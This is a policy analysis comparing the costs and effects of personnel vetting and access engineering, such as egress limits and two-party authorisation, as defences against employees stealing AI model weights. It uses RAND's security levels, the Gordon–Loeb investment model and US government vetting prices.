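# The cost-effectiveness of staff reinvestigation and access restrictions against insider theft of AI model weights

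## Two ways to protect model weights from the people who work with them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them on thousands of specialised processors until the model can write, translate or program. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

Most efforts to protect model weights are aimed at outside hackers, but a developer's own staff already have passwords, permissions and a reason to be in the system. Insider theft is the deliberate copying of protected material by someone with legitimate access to the organisation's systems. Developers can guard against it through vetting and access engineering. Vetting means checking whether a person can be trusted with access; here, it refers to the checks that employers repeat after hiring. Access engineering means designing systems so that few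 people can reach the weights and none can copy them alone or unnoticed. Both cost money and take up honest employees' working time.

### What a thief gains, and who could take it

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A rival building an equivalent model would also need the processors, training data and methods. A thief with the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

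A developer also can't control how a stolen copy is used. A company that offers its model as an online service can refuse dangerous requests and close abusers' accounts, but neither safeguard applies to a stolen copy, and no one can recall it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The size of model weights helps the defender. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up terabytes of storage. No employee can memorise one, so a thief has to send the weights over a cable or carry them out on a disk. The ideas behind a model are much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on a training technique. Access engineering would do little against an insider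 if a developer could not gather its weights on a few guarded servers.

Several kinds of staff can reach those servers. Researchers train finished models further and study how they work internally, and RAND notes that popular software for this work gives its users full access to the weights. In a loosely run organisation, researchers may also copy the weights to another server for convenience. Infrastructure engineers make the model run faster, and site-reliability engineers, who keep the service running, manage the storage that holds the model. Administrators control permissions and encryption keys. RAND also treats anyone who can edit the code that guards the weights as having sensitive access. This is sensible because such a person could add a backdoor for later use.

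People outside the developer can also have access to the weights. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Under that policy, a second company's systems could also hold the weights.

An insider thief may have had no bad intentions when he joined. Intelligence services sometimes train a candidate before he applies for the job, but they also bribe, threaten or persuade people who are already inside. RAND stresses that the recruiter can lie about who he is. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear of a scheme that claims to slow it down, and never learn which government was behind it. The basic argument for checking staff again is that a background check at hiring can't detect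 a motive that arises three years later.

### Checking people: from reinvestigation to continuous vetting

A periodic reinvestigation repeats a current employee's background investigation at a fixed interval, traditionally every five years for US Top Secret clearances. An engineer who received her clearance in 2010 would fill in the security questionnaire again in 2015, and investigators would check for changes in her finances, police record and foreign contacts. If she ran into serious debt in 2011, the government might not find out for four years unless she or a colleague reported it.

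Continuous vetting, called "continuous evaluation" in older sources, is meant to close that gap. It uses automated checks of criminal, financial and other records to raise an alert when something new appears. One component is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and sends a notice if a later arrest matches them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out background investigations for much of the US government, planned to start enrolling contractor staff in Rap Back on 1 April 2026. It planned to begin with people whose fingerprints it had on file from May 2018 onwards.

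Many alerts contain nothing new, because the employee has already reported the arrest or debt. The government's list of performance measures, *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026), therefore includes both the number of alerts that staff triage and the share that neither the employee nor a third party had previously reported. Actionable alerts are those that need follow-up and had not been reported, and they are the better measure of what the automated checks add.

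The US government has almost entirely replaced periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. DCSA retired its periodic reinvestigation products at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. With a few exceptions, DCSA now offers only enrolment in continuous vetting, though it is still processing reinvestigations that agencies ordered earlier. The number of reinvestigations agencies scheduled had already fallen from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026.

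The change came slightly earlier for contractors. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance dated 22 April, ended periodic reinvestigations for contractor staff in national security work, and DCSA announced the change publicly on 19 May. These staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, but a full investigation no longer follows. According to official metrics quoted in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, agencies now use the few remaining reinvestigations mainly to resolve significant issues under continuous vetting, until new investigative products arrive.

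The replacement is unfinished. The Performance Accountability Council put adoption of continuous vetting at 78 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and set September 2028 as the date for enrolling everyone. It rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because system improvements were late. Automated vetting also still needs investigators. DCSA's open background investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in that quarter, and the council gave follow-up on continuous-vetting alerts as one reason.

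"Reinvestigation" can thus mean the older practice of a full investigation every five years, which older studies measure, or the current stream of automated alerts with human follow-up, which recent government figures mostly measure. Evidence about one may not apply to the other.

The federal rules apply only partly to a private laboratory, because they cover government employees and contractor staff with national security duties. An AI developer whose researchers hold no clearances cannot order a government investigation of them or enroll their fingerprints in Rap Back on its own authority. It can hire a commercial firm to monitor court and credit records with the employees' consent, but it would probably see fewer kinds of record than the government does, and its staff could more easily take a job elsewhere if they disliked being monitored.

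### Restricting what anyone can take

Access engineering restricts what the system allows, for example with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. RAND describes a server that holds the weights and accepts any code a researcher uploads, but returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. A thief could shorten this by storing each number less precisely or taking only part of the model, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller than the whole. Copying a tenth of the data would still take 28 years.

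The cap applies equally to honest researchers and spies, so nobody has to work out who is a spy, but honest researchers have to wait for their results too. Unlike background checks on employees, the cap also obstructs an outsider who has stolen an employee's login.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of weight security uses the framework in RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff from leading AI companies, government specialists and two experts on insider threats. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for increasingly capable attackers. From this it built five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The selection that follows covers only the measures most relevant to insiders.

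| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures aimed at people | Measures aimed at access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | Access controls and a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Regular training and test phishing emails | Weights on servers only, open to the relevant development team |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks on all staff; extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access | Caps on the number of people; interfaces that resist copying; approval of sensitive code changes by at least two people |
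| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | A programme modelled on the US scheme for people who handle nuclear weapons; occasional integrity tests | A hardware cap on all output, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for staff with sensitive access | Extreme isolation of the weights; nobody works with the system alone |

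RAND's framework does not cover insiders until SL3, even though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A developer could therefore meet the SL2 benchmark in full and have almost no defence against a dishonest engineer.

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code on the weights through a connection with capped output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. It also recommended screening staff every six months, ten times as often as under the old Top Secret cycle, although the government was already moving away from checks at fixed intervals. RAND refers readers to government guides for the details of an insider-threat programme, so a private developer would have to work out for itself which parts it can lawfully and practically copy.

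The framework remains in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it in July 2026 to protect algorithmic know-how, with five parallel levels. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being, but that judgement may be out of date. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND describes a design for guarding weights that it says operators could build today from proven technology. The design depends on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Those conditions suit running a finished model for a government client far better than they suit research on a new model, which is the work many of the insiders do.

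RAND also picked out eight urgent priorities for leading developers. They include reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights, starting an insider-threat programme, gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, and hardening the interfaces through which staff use them. RAND thought developers could achieve most of the eight within about a year. It did not rank them by cost or by how much theft each would prevent per dollar. Its only comment on their relative difficulty is that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, is harder to implement than the rest.

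The experts behind the RAND report agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which contribute most to security, so they could not have supplied an agreed ranking. Nearly all of them accepted that insiders are a serious risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered very useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, and others considered ineffective and severely harmful to it. RAND reports these disagreements about cost and effect without putting numbers on either.

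RAND argues for pursuing several defences at once because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Good software security won't stop a burglar, for example. This argument is weaker for vetting and access restrictions, because they largely address the same attack. A researcher who takes a bribe to copy the weights might fail because a check revealed his sudden money trouble, or because access restrictions kept him from copying the files. If either is likely enough to stop him, the other adds less than it would on its own.

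Developers have limited security budgets and researchers whose time is valuable, so they can't follow all of RAND's advice. They have to decide what to do first and how far to take it, which depends on which measure prevents more theft for each additional dollar or hour of researchers' time.

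## How to compare the two measures: expected loss, cost and interaction

Vetting and access engineering interrupt the same theft at different points. Someone with access has to decide to steal, keep that access long enough to try, and get a copy out. The expected annual loss is the yearly probability of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do, and a simple formula gives each of those steps its own term:

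Expected annual loss = N × q × (1 − d) × s × D

N is the number of people with access to the weights, and q is the chance that each of them would attempt a theft in a given year. Vetting removes someone who would attempt a theft before they try with probability d, so the attempt goes ahead with probability 1 − d. An attempt succeeds with probability s, and a successful theft does damage D.

Imagine a developer that gives 1,000 people access, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of attempting a theft in any year. It can expect 0.1 attempts a year, or one a decade. If it does no vetting and half of all attempts succeed, it can expect one successful theft every 20 years. At $1 billion of damage per theft, the expected annual loss is $50 million. These are invented round numbers, useful only for seeing how the terms behave. (Strictly, the multiplication gives the expected number of thefts, 0.05 a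 year. The chance of at least one is 4.9 percent, and the gap matters only when thefts are likely.)

Vetting raises d only when it leads to an insider's removal in time to prevent the theft. An alert that arrives a week after the copying may help a prosecutor, but it doesn't raise d. Vetting may also lower q, if employees who know about the checks decide not to try. Access engineering lowers N by taking people off the access list. It lowers s through egress limits, two-party authorization (a system-enforced rule that a sensitive action needs a second person's approval) and similar obstacles.

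Nobody knows q. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That record is compatible with a q of one in 10,000 or one in a million, and with thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed. D is hardly better known and changes over time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training compute levels off near the amount GPT-4 needed. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a comparable model, which has been falling about fourfold a year, and the thief would still have to pay to run the model. At that rate, if GPT-4 cost the reported $78 million to train, the saving would be about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. The thief's saving is a poor estimate of the damage, though, because a developer can lose far more in sales than a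 rival saves on training.

### Cutting the access list

If the imaginary developer cuts the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50, the expected loss falls by 95 percent, to $2.5 million. Vetting alone would need d = 0.95 to achieve the same result, which means removing 19 of every 20 would-be thieves before they act. This arithmetic strongly supports the experts who told RAND that access should fall to the low tens.

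The arithmetic holds only if everyone on the list is equally likely to attempt theft and equally likely to succeed. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 are researchers who use the weights through monitored tools and would succeed in 5 percent of attempts, while the other 50 are administrators who would succeed in 90 percent. The developer takes the researchers off the list but keeps the administrators, because it can't run the servers without them. This removes 95 percent of the people but only 51 percent of the risk, so the cut reduces risk as much as vetting with d = 0.51.

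The people who keep access may also be more likely to receive an offer. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes earlier work that treats the problem as a game between the defender, a well-resourced outside attacker and the insider. Such an attacker would approach the administrators first. If each administrator is three times as likely to attempt a theft as a researcher, removing access for all 950 researchers eliminates only 26 percent of the risk.

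The effect of shortening the access list therefore depends largely on where thieves come from. The number of employees who steal for their own reasons, such as debt or a grudge, should fall roughly in proportion to the length of the list. But a foreign intelligence service that approaches two employees a year can keep doing so when the list is shorter, so q rises as N falls and their product barely changes. The service may still find it harder to recruit someone from 50 candidates than from 1,000, and a developer can reserve access for people it has known for years, whose q may be lower than average. A short list may still be worthwhile, but the percentage of people removed from it is a poor estimate of how much the risk falls.

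### What each measure adds to the other

In the earlier example of 1,000 people with identical risks, suppose that vetting costs $2,000 per person each year, or $2 million in total, and removes one in five would-be thieves in time. Suppose also that a package of egress limits and two-party authorization costs $20 million a year, mostly in researchers' time, and cuts s from 0.5 to 0.1.

| | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per dollar | Net benefit |
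|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting alone | $2 million | $40 million | $10 million | $5.00 | $8 million |
| Restrictions alone | $20 million | $10 million | $40 million | $2.00 | $20 million |
| Both | $22 million | $8 million | $42 million | $1.91 | $20 million |

Vetting prevents $10 million of expected loss on its own but only $2 million once the restrictions are in place, because it removes a fifth of whatever loss remains. Likewise, the restrictions prevent $40 million alone but $32 million after vetting. Adding the two standalone figures gives $50 million, the entire expected loss, but the measures together prevent only $42 million.

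A shorter access list affects the return on vetting differently from a lower s. If the developer cut its list from 1,000 people to 200 instead of buying the package, the expected loss would again fall to $10 million, and vetting would again prevent $2 million of it. But vetting 200 people would cost only $400,000, so each dollar would still prevent $5 of loss. Because the cost of vetting is proportional to the number of people vetted, its return depends on the expected loss per person with access, q × s × D, which obstacles to copying reduce but a shorter list does not. In a real programme, shortening the list would probably reduce the return somewhat, because a permanent team of investigators costs much the same whatever the length of the list.

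The multiplication also assumes that d and s are independent, and they may not be. Suppose half of would-be thieves are careless and succeed 20 percent of the time, while the other half are skilled and succeed 80 percent of the time. If vetting removes 40 percent of the careless ones and none of the skilled ones, d is still 0.2 overall, but the expected loss falls by 8 percent instead of 20, because most of the people removed would have failed anyway.

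The dependence can also run the other way. If the restrictions stop four-fifths of thieves, vetting could prevent all the remaining thefts by removing exactly the other fifth, or none of them by removing only people the restrictions would have stopped. The combined saving in the imaginary case could therefore be anywhere from $40 million to $50 million, and would be $42 million if the measures were independent.

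Under two-party authorization, a thief who needs an accomplice succeeds only if both are still employed at the time of the theft. If vetting has an independent 20 percent chance of removing each conspirator, both remain 64 percent of the time, so vetting breaks up 36 percent of such pairs, compared with 20 percent of lone thieves. Access restrictions can therefore increase the percentage of the remaining expected loss that vetting prevents, even though they make that loss smaller.

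### Benefit per dollar and net benefit

In the table, vetting has the higher benefit per dollar (loss prevented divided by cost), at $5 against $2 for the restrictions. But the restrictions have the higher net benefit (loss prevented minus cost), at $20 million against $8 million for vetting. The rankings differ because the restrictions are much larger in scale. Once the developer has vetted everyone, it can't spend another $18 million on vetting at the same rate of return.

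A security chief with a fixed $2 million should choose vetting. A board setting the budget should look at net benefit and at what each measure would add to those already in place. Adding restrictions to vetting prevents a further $32 million in expected losses for $20 million, which is worth paying. If restrictions are already in place, vetting costs $2 million and prevents $2 million in expected losses, so it breaks even and either choice is reasonable.

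The unknown values of q and D scale every measure's benefit equally, so vetting prevents two and a half times as much loss per dollar as the restrictions whether the expected loss is $5 million or $500 million. Net benefit, however, depends on the size of the expected loss. At these prices, and if only one measure is chosen, neither pays for itself when the expected loss is below $10 million. Vetting has the higher net benefit between $10 million and $30 million, and the restrictions do above $30 million. People who disagree about how likely a theft is can therefore agree that vetting prevents more loss per dollar and still disagree about whether to buy the restrictions.

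### How much to spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

A developer can almost always deepen its vetting or tighten its restrictions further, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the best-known economic model of that decision. In the model, a firm faces an attack with probability t. If the firm spends nothing extra, the attack succeeds with probability v. A successful attack costs the firm λ, so the expected loss is v × t × λ. For model weights, t corresponds roughly to N × q × (1 − d), v to s, and λ to D. Spending an amount z lowers v, and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

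How much a firm should spend on security depends on how quickly the returns diminish. In the simplest case, every additional million removes the same percentage of the remaining loss. Call the initial expected loss E and the rate of reduction k. After the firm has spent z, the remaining loss is E × e^(−kz), where e is about 2.718. The firm should stop when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens when kE × e^(−kz) = 1, so the best amount to spend is ln(kE)/k. As a share of the initial expected loss, that is ln(kE)/(kE), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when kE equals e. The share is smaller if spending is much more effective than that, because little risk soon remains, or much less effective, because the firm gains little from it.

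Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 percent ceiling for this pattern and for one other, in which the breach probability is v/(αz + 1)^β and α and β measure how productive the spending is. With β = 1, the ceiling drops to 25 percent. These are percentages of the expected loss, not the value of the asset, so the 37 percent ceiling for the imaginary developer is about $18 million a year, even though a single theft would cost $1 billion.

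The ceiling also holds beyond those two patterns. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, considered a firm choosing among several protections, each of which multiplies the probability of loss by some factor. If the protections are independent, their factors multiply together, as 1 − d and s do. He proved that optimal spending stays below 1/e of the expected loss if each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the previous dollar did.

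To derive that condition from his list of protections, Lelarge had to assume that the firm could buy any fraction of each. Under that assumption, the hypothetical developer would buy all of the vetting and about three-quarters of the restrictions, for $16.5 million, or 33 percent of the expected loss. If the restrictions come only as a complete package, its best choice costs at least $20 million, or 40 percent, which exceeds the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that fixed costs would raise the share. This is a practical concern for access engineering, since a network that is only half isolated provides no isolation.

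Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every pattern that satisfied their assumptions. Willemson showed that it doesn't in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by constructing cases within those assumptions where the best level of spending comes arbitrarily close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve, the best level came close to 100 percent. In his extreme cases, the curve is nearly a straight line, so each dollar removes almost as much loss as the one before until hardly any is left.

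Cutting an access list can look similar. If staff are identical, each person the hypothetical developer removes reduces expected loss by $50,000. If each removal costs $45,000 in lost work, every removal is worthwhile, and the developer would spend 90 percent of the original expected loss to eliminate it. Real lists are unlikely to be so uniform. Taking access away from people who never use it costs almost nothing, while taking it from the last few engineers would stop the work altogether.

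They also show that protecting badly exposed information may not be worth the money. On one of their curves, a firm with $400,000 at stake should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10 percent, because the information is already safe enough, or above about 70 percent, because a given sum then buys too little protection. A developer whose weights sit on hundreds of researchers' machines could be above the upper threshold.

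Three assumptions in Gordon and Loeb's model fit insider theft of weights badly. One is that the probability of attack is fixed, so the firm can reduce only its vulnerability. Gordon and Loeb mention in a footnote that restricting employee access could lower the threat, but they leave that option out of the analysis. Vetting would lower the threat too.

They also leave out attackers who adapt. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs his own costs and gains, and finds that the defender may do best to spend up to the full potential loss. The best policy can also jump between spending heavily and spending nothing. Heavy spending can make sense because it deters attempts. A recruiter won't bribe an engineer if the attempt looks too unlikely to succeed, so lowering s also lowers q. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model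 for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to attacks that come in clusters, as they might if an intelligence service recruited several employees at once.

The size of the loss is the most serious difficulty. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average, which is unrealistic for a loss that could destroy it. A firm that dislikes risk should spend more. They say the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. Theft of a frontier model's weights may well be such a case. The 37 percent rule is at best a rough guide to what a developer should spend to protect its own business.

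### When other people bear the damage

The λ in Gordon and Loeb's model is the firm's own loss. For losses that fall on other people, they refer readers to the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, whose 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His leading example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in America but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. It was almost impossible for customers to prove the bank wrong, so banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, so they had much less fraud. Anderson argues more generally that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the party that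 suffers if it fails.

He also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), applied the same reasoning to companies and concluded that they may rationally invest less in cybersecurity than society would want.

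Theft of model weights harms both the developer and others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists harm to the developer's business, the loss of a country's technological lead, and misuse of the stolen copy. The developer bears the business harm directly but only a small part of the other two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that developers have to deploy a model safely. The developer's own loss is also limited, because a bankrupt company can't pay for further harm.

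This affects which measure a developer buys as well as how much it spends. Suppose the imaginary developer would bear only half of the $1 billion. Its own expected loss is then $25 million a year. Vetting would save it $5 million and cost $2 million, while the restrictions would save it only the $20 million they cost, so it buys only vetting. Counting everyone's losses, the restrictions have a net benefit of $20 million a year and vetting only $8 million, so the developer's choice, though sensible for itself, leaves society $12 million a year worse off than the restrictions would.

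The costs may tilt the choice in the same direction. Researchers delayed by an egress limit or a second approval lose working time that the developer pays for. But when a check wrongly casts suspicion on an honest employee, part of the harm falls on her, through lost privacy and perhaps a damaged career. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of vetting, although it will eventually notice if good people leave or refuse to join.

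It is unclear how much developers underspend on security. They already have strong reasons to protect models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and they need no outside pressure to adopt measures that save them more than they cost. Competition can even lead developers to spend more than is best for society. If a thief wants any frontier model and picks the easiest target, part of what one developer gains from better security comes from diverting the theft to another developer. This effect is weaker when the thief wants a particular model or when the whole industry has strong security.

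In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American regimes that enforce security standards in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, and used penalties and rewards to change firms' incentives. For AI developers, Mitch and colleagues judged that legally enforced standards would bring the most security and the heaviest burden on industry. Among the voluntary options, they suggest giving developers more access to government personnel vetting programmes. That could raise d for a private laboratory above what commercial record checks achieve. If the government paid for part of the vetting, it would look even cheaper compared with restrictions that the developer had to fund itself.

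## What reinvestigation and continuous vetting cost

The imaginary developer in the previous section paid $2,000 per person each year for vetting. The US government charges far less for the checks themselves. DCSA, which carries out most federal background investigations, publishes its prices because it bills the agencies that order the checks. In August 2025, DCSA (2025) announced its rates for fiscal 2027, which took effect on 1 October 2026. It had expected to raise them by 10 percent but held them at the previous year's level.

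### Government prices

DCSA sorts its investigations into five tiers, with Tier 3 used for Secret clearances and Tier 5 for Top Secret. A first Tier 5 investigation costs $5,890 and a reinvestigation $3,230, while a Tier 3 reinvestigation costs $410. For continuous vetting, an agency outside the Defense Department pays $6.95 a month for each person it enrolls, or $83.40 a year. The Defense Department's rates are higher because they include adjudication, in which officials decide whether someone should keep a clearance based on the investigators' findings. In the table, each reinvestigation fee is spread over the traditional interval between reinvestigations.

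| Clearance and customer | Reinvestigation fee | Interval | Reinvestigation, per year | Continuous vetting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, outside the Defense Department | $3,230 | 5 years | $646 | $83.40 |
| Top Secret, Defense Department | $3,580 | 5 years | $716 | $94.80 |
| Secret, outside the Defense Department | $410 | 10 years | $41 | $83.40 |
| Secret, Defense Department | $690 | 10 years | $69 | $94.80 |

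For Top Secret holders, continuous vetting costs about an eighth as much as reinvestigation. For Secret holders, it costs twice as much as reinvestigation outside the Defense Department and over a third more inside it. The Secret figures leave out an extra $1,056 interview that some reinvestigations trigger. If two in five Secret reinvestigations triggered one, continuous vetting and reinvestigation would cost an agency outside the Defense Department about the same over ten years.

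Investigators' time probably explains most of the gap between the two levels. When an agency orders the parts of an investigation separately, a credit check costs $12 and an FBI fingerprint check $10, but an in-depth interview with the employee costs $1,139 and an interview with someone who knows him costs $424. One interview with the employee, four with acquaintances and a $275 record search add up to $3,110, close to the price of a Top Secret reinvestigation. Continuous vetting is cheap because investigators conduct interviews only when an alert warrants one.

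The Top Secret prices are the better guide for staff who can copy model weights, given what a stolen copy could be worth, but they are not very stable. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists a Top Secret reinvestigation at $2,430 in fiscal 2024, and the price rose by a third over the next two years. Now that DCSA has retired the product, the $646 a year is mainly a benchmark for checks that rely on human investigators.

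### RAND's estimate of the savings

Before the government switched to continuous vetting, *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues, 2019), a RAND report for the Pentagon, estimated that replacing periodic reinvestigation would save $27.84 billion over 25 years. The report assumed 1.5 million Top Secret holders, reinvestigated every six years, and 3.6 million Secret holders, reinvestigated every ten. It priced continuous monitoring at $5 per person per month, the top of the range private companies had quoted. On these assumptions, the government would save about $30 billion on Top Secret holders and spend $2.16 billion more on Secret holders. For the Secret group, monitoring would break even at about $3.60 per person per month.

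The estimate is probably about double what it should be. A saving of $30 billion across 1.5 million people is $20,000 each. Over 25 years, four reinvestigations at $5,596 would cost $22,384 and monitoring would cost $1,500, a saving of $20,884. That is close to $20,000, but $5,596 was the 2018 price of a first Top Secret investigation. A reinvestigation cost $3,065, according to DCSA. At that price, the saving on Top Secret holders falls to about $16 billion and the overall saving to about $14 billion. Fiscal 2027 prices, with the same headcount and intervals, give roughly $12 billion.

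Luckey and colleagues also left out the cost of examining people whose records raise an alert, though they chose the $5 price partly to allow for extra costs. Federal News Network's *Enrolling more security clearance holders in continuous evaluation could save billions* added that nobody outside government knew what agencies had already spent building the monitoring systems. For Top Secret holders, the price difference is so large that these missing costs would not change which option is cheaper.

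An AI developer would see little of this saving. The government saved money by ending expensive reinvestigations, in which investigators interviewed an employee's neighbours every five years. Most private laboratories have never done this, so continuous vetting is an added cost for them.

### What the fees leave out

The $83.40 fee includes what DCSA calls "Actionable Alert Resolution", but only the Defense Department's higher fee also covers adjudication and the follow-up investigations that some alerts require. Other customers pay DCSA $90 to open each follow-up investigation, plus the price of each item, so one with an in-depth interview costs $1,229.

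The cost of follow-up depends on the number of alerts. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people enrolled in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, a workforce of 1,000 would generate about 45 a year. If every alert led to an interview, follow-up would cost about $56,000 a year, or $56 per person, raising the cost of continuous vetting from $83.40 to $139 per person. That is an upper estimate, since many alerts need only a phone call or a document. The Defense Department pays only $11.40 extra per person for adjudication and follow-up together, which for 1,000 people would cover nine interviews if none of it went to adjudication.

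Follow-up cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council, and helped push DCSA's total queue from 98,000 in January to above 152,000. Investigating all 27,000 at $1,229 each would cost about $33 million. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that 948,000 contractor staff are in continuous vetting, about a quarter of everyone enrolled. That implies a total of about 3.8 million people, whose fees come to more than $300 million a year. The cost of clearing the backlog is small next to those fees, so the shortage may be of trained investigators more than of money. A private laboratory that needs the same skills would be hiring from the same small pool.

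The backlog also causes delays for employers. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor Mantech, told a federal advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving into new positions. DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people who generate alerts. Jamison also reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. It classed 92 percent as low risk and 2 percent as high risk. The department evidently counts alerts more broadly than DCSA does, but the proportions suggest that reviewers spend most of their time on harmless cases.

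Delays matter more for first clearances than for repeat checks, because an employee normally keeps working during a repeat check. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony for Congress's audit office, put the average time for a Top Secret clearance at 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. DCSA had cut the investigation, one stage of that process, to 60 days by mid-2026, counting the fastest 90 percent of cases. About four in five new workers can start earlier on a preliminary decision. In June 2026 DCSA claimed that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), but the official averages were still far from that.

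DCSA is also building a computer system for vetting, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which was due in 2019 and is still unfinished. Czyz reported that the Defense Department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and older vetting systems by the end of fiscal 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion on NBIS by the end of fiscal 2031. Spread over seven years and 3.8 million people, the second sum is about $83 per person per year, about the same as the annual fee. Only part of that is for continuous vetting, since NBIS also handles ordinary background investigations. Customers may not be paying that part in full, as DCSA says it is still working towards full-cost recovery. A private developer wouldn't have to build a comparable system, because a commercial monitoring firm spreads the cost of its own over many clients.

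The fees also exclude employees' time. Contractor staff spend time on the five-yearly questionnaire, and Smith (2026) explains in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that their employers' security offices have to track who is due and submit the paperwork. If the form takes a researcher four hours and her time costs $250 an hour, it costs $1,000 every five years, or $200 a year, which is more than twice the monitoring fee. Government estimates based on fees omit this cost, which matters more in a laboratory because a researcher's time is worth more than most civil servants' time.

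Wrongly suspending staff could cost even more. If a laboratory with 1,000 staff, each costing $500,000 a year, suspends one in ten of the people who generate its 45 actionable alerts, almost all of those suspended will be honest, because very few employees are thieves. If they can do no useful work for 13 days, the average review time at Homeland Security, the laboratory loses about $80,000 a year. The loss rises to about $370,000 if each suspension lasts 60 days. Giving suspended staff work that doesn't involve the weights can reduce the loss, but it is hard to undo the harm to someone whose colleagues have heard that he is under investigation.

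### What a private developer can buy

An AI company cannot simply buy checks at DCSA's prices, because DCSA sells them to government customers through agreements between agencies. A company can obtain clearances for its staff only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for classified work, and it may then request only as many clearances as that work needs. Guarding the company's own model weights doesn't qualify. Clearances are also reserved for US citizens, with limited exceptions. A developer with defence contracts may therefore have some cleared engineers, but they may not be the ones who handle the weights. The government would have to change these rules to adopt Mitch and colleagues' proposal to open its vetting programmes to AI developers.

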